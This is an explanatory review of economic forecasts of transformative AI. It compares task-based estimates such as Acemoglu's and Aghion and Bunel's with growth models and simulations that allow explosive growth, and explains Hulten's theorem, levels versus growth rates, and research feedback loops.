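# How far economic models can forecast the effects of transformative AI

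## What is being forecast, and with what kinds of model

Economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much AI will raise output and productivity, and how it will affect wages and jobs. Economists, banks, international organisations and AI research groups have published many since 2023, mostly for the decade from 2025 to 2035. Some forecasts concern AI much like today's, while others concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

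*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 of a percentage point a year. Forecasts from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are only slightly higher. The forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs is in the middle of the range. The highest forecasts come from two simulations, one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and the other by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch's figure is more than four hundred times Acemoglu's.

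| Forecast | What grows | Where | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | total factor productivity | United States | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | productivity and GDP | United States | +0.15 points |
| IMF | productivity | Europe | +0.2 points |
| OECD (2024) | total factor productivity | United States | +0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs | labour productivity | United States | +1.5 points |
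| Korinek and Suh | output | advanced economy | 18% in total |
| Epoch AI | output | world | 30% in total |

These figures are less comparable than they look in a single column, because they measure three different quantities in several different places. The top two are total growth rates, while the others are additions to the growth that would have happened anyway. A chart in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares such forecasts by applying every rate to US GDP, including Epoch's rate for the world and one from the consultancy McKinsey for 47 countries. That is reasonable for an illustration, but most of the lines show paths for US GDP that nobody forecast.

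The fourteen forecasts are not independent. The IMF and the European Central Bank both used Acemoglu's method, so part of the cluster at the low end reflects one shared formula. The Bank for International Settlements estimated the effect on GDP by assuming that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a number it took from Goldman Sachs and from a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

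### Output, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Growth here means growth in real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. AI may worsen the omissions in GDP. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, point to free digital goods and to quality improvements in personalised services, which the statistics largely miss. A forecast could therefore be right about GDP but a poor guide to how much better off people are.

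Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for, so it rises when the same people with the same equipment produce more. The quantities fit together in a standard approximation:

growth of GDP ≈ growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

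The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, conventionally about 60 percent in the United States, and the capital share is the rest. In the mildest of the three futures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), TFP in 2030 is 0.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Better technology makes investment more attractive, so the capital stock is also 2.3 percent higher, while employment hardly changes. With a capital share of 0.4, GDP is higher by 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3, or about 1.6 percent. The size of the forecast effect therefore depends on whether it is reported as TFP or GDP. Added capital is also why the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth become 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

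The labour share also matters in itself, because GDP can grow without raising total wages. In the most extreme of the three futures, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the labour share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital collect the entire gain. Eight of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's list do not discuss the labour share.

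### Levels and growth rates

A technology can make an economy permanently richer without making it grow permanently faster. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give an example in which AI makes knowledge workers 30 percent more productive and knowledge work is 60 percent of the economy. Output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. If that takes ten years, growth is about 1.7 percentage points faster during that time and then returns to its old rate, which is called a level effect. If AI also speeds up invention, so that growth stays one point higher permanently, there is a growth effect as well. Their baseline is productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year, which makes output about a third larger after 20 years. The level effect raises that increase to a little under 60 percent, and both effects together nearly double output.

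The gap keeps widening after that. After forty years, the economy with only the level effect is still 18 percent ahead of where it would have been, and the economy with both effects is about 75 percent ahead. But the two are hard to tell apart over the first ten years, the period most of the forecasts cover. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year "over a 10-year period" is compatible with either. According to the account in AI Frontiers, steam, electricity and computers mostly delivered level effects. Whether AI will do more depends largely on whether it can take over research.

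Small differences in annual growth rates add up over time. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) applies 1.3 percentage points a year, the top of a later OECD range, to a US economy of about $32 trillion. Annual output would be $416 billion higher after one year and over $4 trillion higher after ten.

An economy that becomes N times as large in T years has grown at an average annual rate of N^(1/T) − 1, so one that doubles in 15 years has grown 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time has grown 16.6 percent a year. Discussions of AI and growth often skip this calculation. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and interprets this as growth of 100 percent a year. But without a stated interval, the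 remark is hardly a forecast. One doubling in that decade would require growth of only 7.2 percent a year, and three would require 23 percent.

### The tools

Econometric extrapolation is the most familiar kind of model. The economist uses long series of past data to estimate how variables move together, then projects those relations forward, usually as a central path with a margin of error. Official projections also rely on past data in this way, with judgement added. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, breaks down the output that the economy can sustain into the size of the labour force and output per member of it (CBO, 2025). CBO (2026) projects that this output will grow 2.1 percent a year up to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. CBO says the projection already allows for faster productivity growth as generative AI spreads.

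Task-based accounting starts instead with a list of the tasks people do at work. The forecaster estimates what share of those tasks AI can help with, how widely firms will adopt it and how much it saves on each task, then multiplies these estimates to get the rise in productivity over a stated period. The 0.3 × 0.6 calculation above is the simplest version of this method. Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's are more careful versions, and the OECD's also includes the effects that industries have on one another.

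Growth models are systems of equations for how an economy produces goods, accumulates capital and discovers ideas. Economists use them to work out what assumptions about technology and saving imply for the long run, including whether growth settles at a constant rate or keeps rising, and what happens to wages. In a semi-endogenous growth model, for example, research drives growth but ideas become harder to find, so research effort must keep increasing to hold growth steady. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models in which AI automates production, research or both. Some of these models allow explosive growth, which here means world output growing by 30 percent or more in a year. The paper does not assign a probability to any of the outcomes.

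The results of these models depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is above one, output can grow a great deal through abundant tasks alone, but if it is below one, the scarce tasks limit output. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, if tasks accounting for half of all spending became free and unlimited overnight while everyone else carried on as before, output would only double, because the remaining tasks would become a bottleneck. Moving people into those tasks would raise the ceiling but not remove it. With an elasticity of two, there would be no ceiling. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to such bottlenecks, and gives the example of a paper by the growth economists Charles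 Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040.

Simulation models join several such pieces and run them forward to produce a year-by-year path. Epoch AI's model, GATE, links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic growth. With its default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that this result surprised the modellers. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, has said that he does not predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model produces it with some reasonable settings. He said this was because he expects longer timelines and has doubts about the model.

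The remaining tool is the elicited forecast, which summarises the judgements of economists, AI researchers or forecasters with good track records as a median and a range. The people asked may use any of the other tools, or none.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Erdil's remark makes sense once one separates three kinds of statement, which US growth up to 2030 can illustrate.

An unconditional forecast states what will happen, all things considered. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for such forecasts in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median forecast was that GDP would grow by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029.

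A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens. The same economists also made one for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast rose to 3.3 percent.

A scenario shows what would follow from stated assumptions, without assigning them a probability. Korinek and colleagues offer three, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. In these, growth over the twelve months to the start of 2030 is 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent respectively.

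The 15.4 and 3.3 percent growth rates are not directly comparable. The 15.4 is the rate in the final year, when growth is fastest. From mid-2026 to 2030, the economy in that scenario grows by 40 percent, or roughly 10 percent a year. Karger and colleagues described what AI would be able to do and left the economists to judge how fast firms would adopt it, while the extreme scenario also fixes the uptake, with AI touching 30 percent of all tasks in the economy by 2030. That added assumption may explain a good part of the disagreement.

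The three also fail in different ways. Events can refute the 2.5 percent forecast, but they can test the 3.3 percent forecast only if rapid progress arrives, which the economists gave a 14 percent chance on average. A scenario is invalid only if its conclusions do not follow from its assumptions, though it may still be useless if the assumptions are far-fetched.

An unconditional forecast is roughly an average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is, though medians across a group do not average exactly. If the economists had expected 15 percent growth under rapid progress rather than 3.3 percent, a 14 percent chance of rapid progress would have raised their overall forecast by about 1.6 points, to around 4 percent. A modest overall forecast can therefore come from a belief that rapid progress is unlikely or from a belief that it would add little to growth, and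 the overall figure alone is not enough to tell which.

Much academic work on transformative AI starts from the assumption that the technology exists. Agrawal and his co-editors told the contributors to their volume to make this assumption and think through what follows, so the contributors did not need to judge whether it will exist.

### Where the numbers inside the models come from

Every model contains parameters, such as the elasticity of substitution or the share of tasks AI can do. Ideally, economists estimate them all from one body of data. When that is impossible, they calibrate the parameters, which means setting them from outside studies or judgement.

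Korinek and colleagues list a source for each of their parameter values, but the quality of the sources varies a good deal. The labour share is a conventional figure. The elasticity of 0.5 goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below one, which implies a bottleneck, to above one, which implies none. For AI itself, they start from measurements for mid-2026, when it could help with about 14 percent of tasks and people used it in perhaps a tenth of the cases where it could help. That comes to 1.4 percent of the work in the economy. The values for 2030, which drive the results, are assumptions. They also can't precisely estimate how quickly displaced workers would find new jobs, because AI has not yet displaced many.

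No economy has ever had transformative AI, so economists cannot compare cases as they can when they study minimum wages across hundreds of places and years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, concede that predicting explosive growth means extrapolating economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The cautious forecasts have a similar problem. They rely on steady growth and a steady labour share, but Trammell and Korinek point out that steady growth is itself recent, since the world economy accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

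The 0.07 and the 30 both depend on choices that no dataset can yet settle. The question is which of these outputs to believe, and whether to treat them as predictions to plan around, claims about what would follow if AI reached a certain point, or only the result of a set of assumptions.

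## The case for forecasting from the tasks AI can do

The lowest of these forecasts comes from one of the simplest methods, and that simplicity is the best argument for the method. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu multiplies four numbers to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. The forecast dates from April 2024, when he first circulated the paper. The four numbers come from published studies, so a reader who thinks one is wrong can replace it and easily recalculate the result. On its web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, last updated in November 2026, the MIT Stone Center provides a dial for each number and asks readers to send in newer studies. The big simulations are much harder to challenge, because a critic has to understand the whole model before changing any part of it.

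The method also shows how small the economic effect of an impressive AI demonstration can be. Copywriters make up about 0.17 percent of the US workforce, according to AI Frontiers. If they earn average pay and 60 percent of national income goes to workers, their pay totals about 0.1 percent of GDP. An AI system that did all their work for free would therefore produce a one-time increase in output of about 0.1 percent.

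### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's formula relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends $100 on making its output, of which $5 goes on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The same output now costs $99. The spare dollar buys about 1 percent more output, so TFP has risen by 5 percent × 20 percent, or 1 percent. When AI makes many tasks cheaper at once, the savings add up:

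TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (the task's share of spending × the saving on that task)

In an efficient economy, the original saving is almost the whole gain, even after some bookkeepers change jobs and firms order more bookkeeping because it is cheaper. People and machines are already working where they are worth most, so moving a few of them to another use that is nearly as good changes output very little. The method therefore needs few inputs, and the forecaster can leave out the elasticity of substitution across tasks, on which the results of the growth models depend heavily.

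The theorem assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and competitive markets, where spending on a task reflects its true cost. It also holds only for small changes, because the spending shares change as costs fall. If tasks are poor substitutes, the cheaper ones take up a shrinking share of spending and each further saving on them has a smaller effect, whereas if tasks are good substitutes, spending shifts towards the cheaper ones and the effect grows.

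The elasticity hardly matters when the change is small. In the bookkeeping example, the exact gain is 1.06 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.25 percent with an elasticity of two. But it matters a great deal when the change is very large, so anyone who expects AI to do most human work cheaply has to take it into account. If AI cut the cost of all the work people now do to a tenth, with that work taking 60 percent of spending and with wages and the cost of capital held fixed, adding up the savings in logarithms, as economists do for large changes, would give a TFP gain of about 300 percent. The exact gain would be about 190 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 540 percent with an elasticity of two.

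### One formula, two answers

In practice nobody can list every task with its cost and its saving, so Acemoglu uses averages:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where using it pays × saving in labour cost × labour share

The calculation includes the labour share because the trials measure savings in workers' time, and wages are only part of a task's cost. Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

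This figure is a ten-year total, but it is easy to misread as an annual one. The economist Tyler Cowen noted the ten-year span in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Acemoglu's first draft, where the total was 0.71 percent. He added that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. Two months later, in *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel got nearly that rate from Acemoglu's formula. Their inputs, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, give 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year.

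| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The MIT Stone Center compares the two papers in this way. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms give each one's contribution to the tenfold gap. Of that gap, 47 percent comes from the share of tasks AI can affect, 33 percent from the share where using AI is profitable, 17 percent from the saving and 3 percent from the labour share.

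The studies measure different things for the most important input, the share of tasks that AI affects. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks language models could significantly speed up. A study for the International Labour Organization, which also rated tasks, estimated 18.5 percent for advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from an IMF paper that rated the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel concede that the IMF figure is not a share of GDP, and use it by assuming that the affected tasks are spread fairly evenly across the economy. So nearly half of the disagreement, measured this way, comes from using two different definitions of when AI affects a task.

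The 23 percent comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of computer vision tasks, such as inspecting parts by eye, in which US firms would find it worth using AI. Acemoglu applied the figure to AI in general. Aghion and Bunel object that computer vision is a poor guide to language models, and that the figure is based on AI getting no cheaper for a decade. Svanberg's team had also estimated how the share would change if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel used those estimates, with a 22 percent annual fall in computing costs taken from another study, to get a share of about 50 percent after ten years. With costs halving every year, the share would be about 80 percent.

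The estimated saving depends on which trials are counted. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain for professionals using ChatGPT and a 14 percent gain for customer service agents in their first month with an AI assistant to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel used the agents' later gain of about 25 percent and added a trial in which programmers worked 55.8 percent faster, which raised the average to 40 percent. Acemoglu had left out the programming trial because he thought it tested too narrow a task.

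The difference in the labour share is hardly a disagreement. Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's value, which was 57 percent in the first draft, the version they used. Using 57 percent in his multiplication gives 0.71 percent, the total in that draft.

Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula with the lowest and highest values they considered defensible for each input. The results range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's forecast at the bottom. The range is wide because the studies available in 2024 left the inputs very uncertain.

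Mixing inputs from different studies creates a further problem, because the inputs are not independent. The trials tested AI on work that suited it well. A definition broad enough to cover 60 percent of tasks must include many where AI helps less, so a 40 percent saving is probably too high an average for the whole group. Acemoglu makes a related adjustment. He separates easy tasks, where success can be readily measured, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough, where the right action depends on the context and AI has no clear measure of success to learn from. Allowing for smaller savings on the hard tasks lowered his first-draft total from 0.71 to under 0.55 percent.

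According to AI Frontiers, Korinek replies that difficulty is a continuum and that AI has been managing harder and harder tasks. This is a good reply, because AI's capabilities have grown a great deal since 2024. But dropping the distinction between easy and hard tasks only restores the forecast of 0.71 percent. To get close to Aghion and Bunel's figure, one must also assume that AI can help with far more tasks than the 2023 ratings indicated.

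### The approximation at larger scales

The MIT Stone Center also fits the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues into the formula. Their full model solves for wages, investment and unemployment as well, but its inputs for AI correspond closely to Acemoglu's. With a labour share of 60 percent throughout, the results for the six years to 2030 are:

| Scenario | Tasks AI affects | How often people use it there | Fall in cost (logarithm) | Product of the inputs | Published TFP gain |
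|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

The gap in the last row is larger than it looks. The product, 0.144, is a logarithm and corresponds to a rise of 15.5 percent. The published 13.4 percent includes about 0.4 points from faster research, which the formula leaves out, so the comparable figure is about 13.0 percent. A direct calculation confirms this. AI affects 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18 percent, of spending, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the exact gain is 1/(0.82 + 0.18 × e^−0.4)² − 1, or 13.0 percent.

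So in a scenario where AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it performs, Hulten's shortcut overstates the TFP gain by about a fifth. For changes up to this size, that error matters little compared with the disagreement over inputs, which differ by a factor of ten between two papers published in the same year. The comparison can't show that the economy will behave as the formula implies, however, because the exact figure comes from a model with the same structure of tasks. The shortcut also becomes less accurate as the changes get larger, as the example of work becoming ten times cheaper showed.

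The table also helps show why the highest estimates differ. Aghion and Bunel and the extreme scenario both have AI in use on 30 percent of tasks (0.60 × 0.50 and 0.50 × 0.60). The gain in the extreme scenario is twice as large almost entirely because it assumes twice the saving on each task. The gain also comes over six years rather than ten. The MIT Stone Center puts the three scenarios at 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year, so Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 is just above the middle one.

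### Estimates from industries and from history

In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief project the gains from AI for 65 US industries. They estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, compared with at most 0.6 in the OECD's 2024 forecast. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work. Such uneven gains can produce a Baumol effect, in which the industries that improve fastest become cheaper, spending shifts towards those that improve slowly, and growth in the whole economy slows. This is the industry-level version of the shift in spending shares that limits Hulten's theorem.

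The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is closer to Acemoglu's. Karger and colleagues report that the model projects that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. In this projection, the boost is fastest in the first decade, and AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run.

Aghion and Bunel checked their task-based estimate against productivity growth during the spread of electricity and computers. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8 percent a year between 1899 and 1913, and 3.1 percent a year between 1921 and 1932, when factories reorganised around electric motors. In the United States, productivity growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year when computers and the internet spread after 1995, then fell to 1.0 percent after 2007. If AI has an effect of the same size, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual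 productivity growth.

The historical figures are for labour productivity and the 0.68 points is for TFP, so they can't be compared directly. If investment keeps pace with output, labour productivity rises by the TFP gain divided by the labour share, which here is 0.68/0.57, or about 1.2 points. The two methods then agree rather well, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because Aghion and Bunel chose both the inputs and the historical comparisons. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's effect is due about now, but counting from ChatGPT would put it around 2050.

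### How quickly the inputs go out of date

The most serious objection to using the 2024 forecasts today is that their inputs are based on AI from 2023 or earlier. The clearest example is the estimate of where AI is cost-effective. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold, or 92 percent, a year. Aghion and Bunel assumed a fall of 22 percent a year in their baseline and 50 percent in their most generous case, and Acemoglu's input does not allow for any fall.

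This correction can be added to the formula, but its effect is limited because the input is a share and can't exceed 100 percent. If using AI paid everywhere that AI could help, Acemoglu's ten-year total would rise from 0.66 to 2.9 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 to 13.7 percent. Cheaper AI alone would therefore raise Acemoglu's forecast to about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is still modest. Firms also pay for more than running the model. They have to reorganise work and make other investments before they save anything, as factories did with electricity.

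The remaining inputs have changed too. Acemoglu's numbers imply that AI will be in use on 4.6 percent of tasks (0.20 × 0.23) after ten years. Korinek and colleagues chose a starting point of 1.4 percent for mid-2026, and they describe the measure of AI use behind it as conservative. They put the productivity gain on those tasks at 35 to 57 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 27. With these newer numbers, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far. That would be roughly half of his forecast for the decade, about two years after he made it.

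This calculation shows what the inputs imply, not whether the gain appears in the productivity statistics. It still suggests that 0.66 percent is too low for the ten years from 2024, unless the spread of AI nearly stops. It also supports the method, because it shows which numbers are out of date and by how much. The newer inputs will need correcting too. Korinek and colleagues use gains from trials and from firms at the frontier. Researchers at Anthropic used conversations with the company's model Claude to estimate a gain that is about four times as large in logarithms and would mean that people work about five times as fast.

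Even generous inputs produce only limited growth, however. Suppose AI could help with every task people do, using it were always profitable, and the saving on each task stayed at 40 percent. Aghion and Bunel's formula would then give a productivity gain of 22.8 percent over ten years, or about 2 percent a year. To get far beyond that, a forecaster has to assume much larger savings on each task or add something the formula leaves out.

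### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving the machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. Acemoglu's forecast counts only the first two.

AI can take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, improve the machines that already do a task, and create new tasks. Acemoglu's forecast counts only the first two effects.

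Leaving out improvements to existing machines probably makes the forecast too low. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so at first it saves almost nothing. The saving grows as the machine gets better and cheaper, and a trial done soon after a tool comes out misses most of that growth.

New tasks are harder to account for, because nobody can rate whether AI will help with work that does not exist yet. They have mattered a great deal in the past. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in earlier work that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the pace of automation over the next thirty years. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, new tasks raise workers' share of income but leave TFP unchanged, because they assume that a new task costs as much as the old ones that people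 still do. If the new work is more valuable than the old, the formula understates the gain.

Leaving out capital is easier to correct, because a forecaster can add the effect of extra investment afterwards. In the extreme scenario the capital stock is 56 percent larger, which is the main reason a 13.4 percent gain in TFP comes with a 32.4 percent gain in GDP. A forecaster can also start from investment. In a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel projected AI's contribution from recent spending on software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate was that AI would add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

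Verschuere and Cameron (2026) object more broadly that economists forecast growth, jobs and prices separately. A forecast of large productivity gains should account for where the displaced workers' wages go, or how far prices fall, and many do not. Their own model derives all its forecasts from how much of each job AI can complete, which ranges from 12 percent in construction to 75 percent in customer service, and how fast AI spreads through firms and starts to replace workers. It predicts that AI will add about $2 trillion to US output in the long run, eliminate around 20 million jobs and lower the price level by 7 to 8 percent.

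The complaint is fair, but Verschuere and Cameron's forecasts for output, jobs and prices, though consistent with each other, all assume that better AI will not raise the ceilings they set, because the rest of the work is physical, regulated or dependent on personal relationships. If robots improve quickly, all three forecasts will be wrong. Both work for a futures trading firm and disclose that they could profit if AI-related assets rise in value.

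Hulten's formula does limit how much incomes can rise. Korinek and colleagues show that the TFP gain equals the rise in wages plus the rise in the return on capital, each weighted by its share of income. In their substantial scenario, wages would rise by 5.5 percent if investors supplied all the extra capital at the old rate of return. If capital is harder to obtain, the return on it rises by 4.6 percent and wages rise by only 1.9 percent. The formula determines the total gain, but it does not determine how workers and owners of capital share it or how many people lose their jobs along the way.

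The largest omission from task-based forecasts may be AI's effect on research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues ask whether AI will be more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, whereas the microscope made further discoveries possible. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research.

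Korinek and colleagues include AI's effect on research in their model and find that it adds very little by 2030. Research spending in the model is a fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, research spending also rises by 5 percent. That lifts TFP growth from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. But new ideas don't speed up automation in this model, and Korinek and colleagues regard the result as a likely lower bound. Much higher forecasts come from models in which AI improves research, which in turn improves AI.

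## The case that growth theory allows explosive growth, and the economists who doubt it

Multiplying task shares by savings gives a productivity gain of only about 2 percent a year, even if AI helps with every task people do. Growth models can produce much higher numbers because they include feedback. Some output is invested in new machines, which produce more output, and research produces technology that can speed up further research. The doubters discussed here accept this mathematics but question how much work would still need people and how quickly that amount could shrink.

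### How automation removes diminishing returns

Economists often describe an economy's output with a production function such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is the capital share, here 0.4. If capital doubles while labour stays the same, output rises by only 32 percent, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. A second computer is less useful to an office worker than the first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

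Suppose an economy has $100 of capital, produces $50 a year, saves 30 percent of that and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear every year. In the first year it invests $15, of which $5 replaces worn-out equipment, so capital grows by 10 percent and output by about 4 percent. Because output grows more slowly than capital, saving shrinks relative to the capital stock each year. Growth stops once output has roughly doubled and capital is six times annual output, because saving is then just enough to replace what wears out.

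If machines can do everything that workers do, a larger stock of machines is also a larger workforce. Doubling the capital then doubles output, and the production function becomes Y = AK. Growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus wear:

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 percent a year

The second year is like the first, with $110 of capital and $55 of output, and growth never slows, even if technology doesn't improve.

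Partial automation falls between these cases. It raises the exponent on capital but leaves it below one. The table starts from the same $100 of capital and $50 of output and holds technology and the workforce constant.

| Exponent on capital (α) | Growth in the first year | Growth after ten years | Eventual size of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 2% | 2 times as large |
| 0.8 | 8% | 6% | 81 times as large |
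| 1 | 10% | 10% | no limit |

So growth can stay high for decades before machines can do everything, but reaching 30 percent this way is much harder. The economy would have to save 70 percent of its income at the same output per unit of capital or, at the same saving rate, produce about $117 a year from each $100 of capital. A copy of an AI system that does a skilled person's job and costs little to run could conceivably produce that much, but factories and office buildings produce far less.

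The assumption of a fixed saving rate also matters. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the growth rate depends on how saving responds to automation. In the simple AK example, a saving rate of 33 percent would produce annual growth of 11.7 percent, and a rate of 14 percent would produce 2.2 percent.

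### When research speeds itself up

The second kind of feedback works through technology. Growth economists describe research with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology and q is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, while φ captures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below one, ideas become harder to find, meaning that constant research effort produces slower and slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on earlier estimates. For technology to keep growing at the same rate with these values, research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles.

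As long as people do the research, effort can't rise that fast for long. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by only a third of a percent a year. AI could change this because better technology would itself supply more research effort, either as more capable AI researchers or as extra output that pays for more of them. Suppose each doubling of technology leads to b doublings of research effort. Growth is then superexponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if

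b × λ / (1 − φ) > 1

With Jones and Tonetti's values, b must exceed three, so each doubling of technology must raise research effort more than eightfold. The condition is easier to meet in a field where the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly.

If the condition holds, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes four years and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the times are 4, 3.2, 2.56 years and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Growth theorists call the end date a singularity. Output can't become infinite, so something the model omits must slow growth before then. If the condition fails, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth fades unless something else keeps adding to research effort.

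Tom Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a similar loop has operated before. For most of history, new ideas allowed the population to grow, and larger populations produced more ideas. The loop broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems even if people do not have more children. Davidson therefore expects superexponential growth by default once the loop works again.

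*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea production function to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better software helps engineers design computer chips, and better chips help researchers develop software. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

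The network matters because sectors that could not sustain an explosion separately may do so together. Suppose every doubling in the quality of software eventually leads to 0.6 of a doubling in software and 0.5 in chips, while every doubling in chips leads to 0.6 of a doubling in chips and 0.5 in software. With software alone, each improvement would be smaller than the last, since one doubling would lead to 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, then 0.22. But if both double, each then improves by 1.1 doublings, then by 1.21, and growth accelerates.

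Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress, with AI doing all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

Korinek co-wrote the paper and also led the work on the three scenarios, in which faster research adds almost nothing by 2030. The two results are compatible, because the scenarios include only a weak version of the economic loop. The six-year forecast is also conditional, because the six years begin only once AI does all software research. The model does not predict when or whether that will happen.

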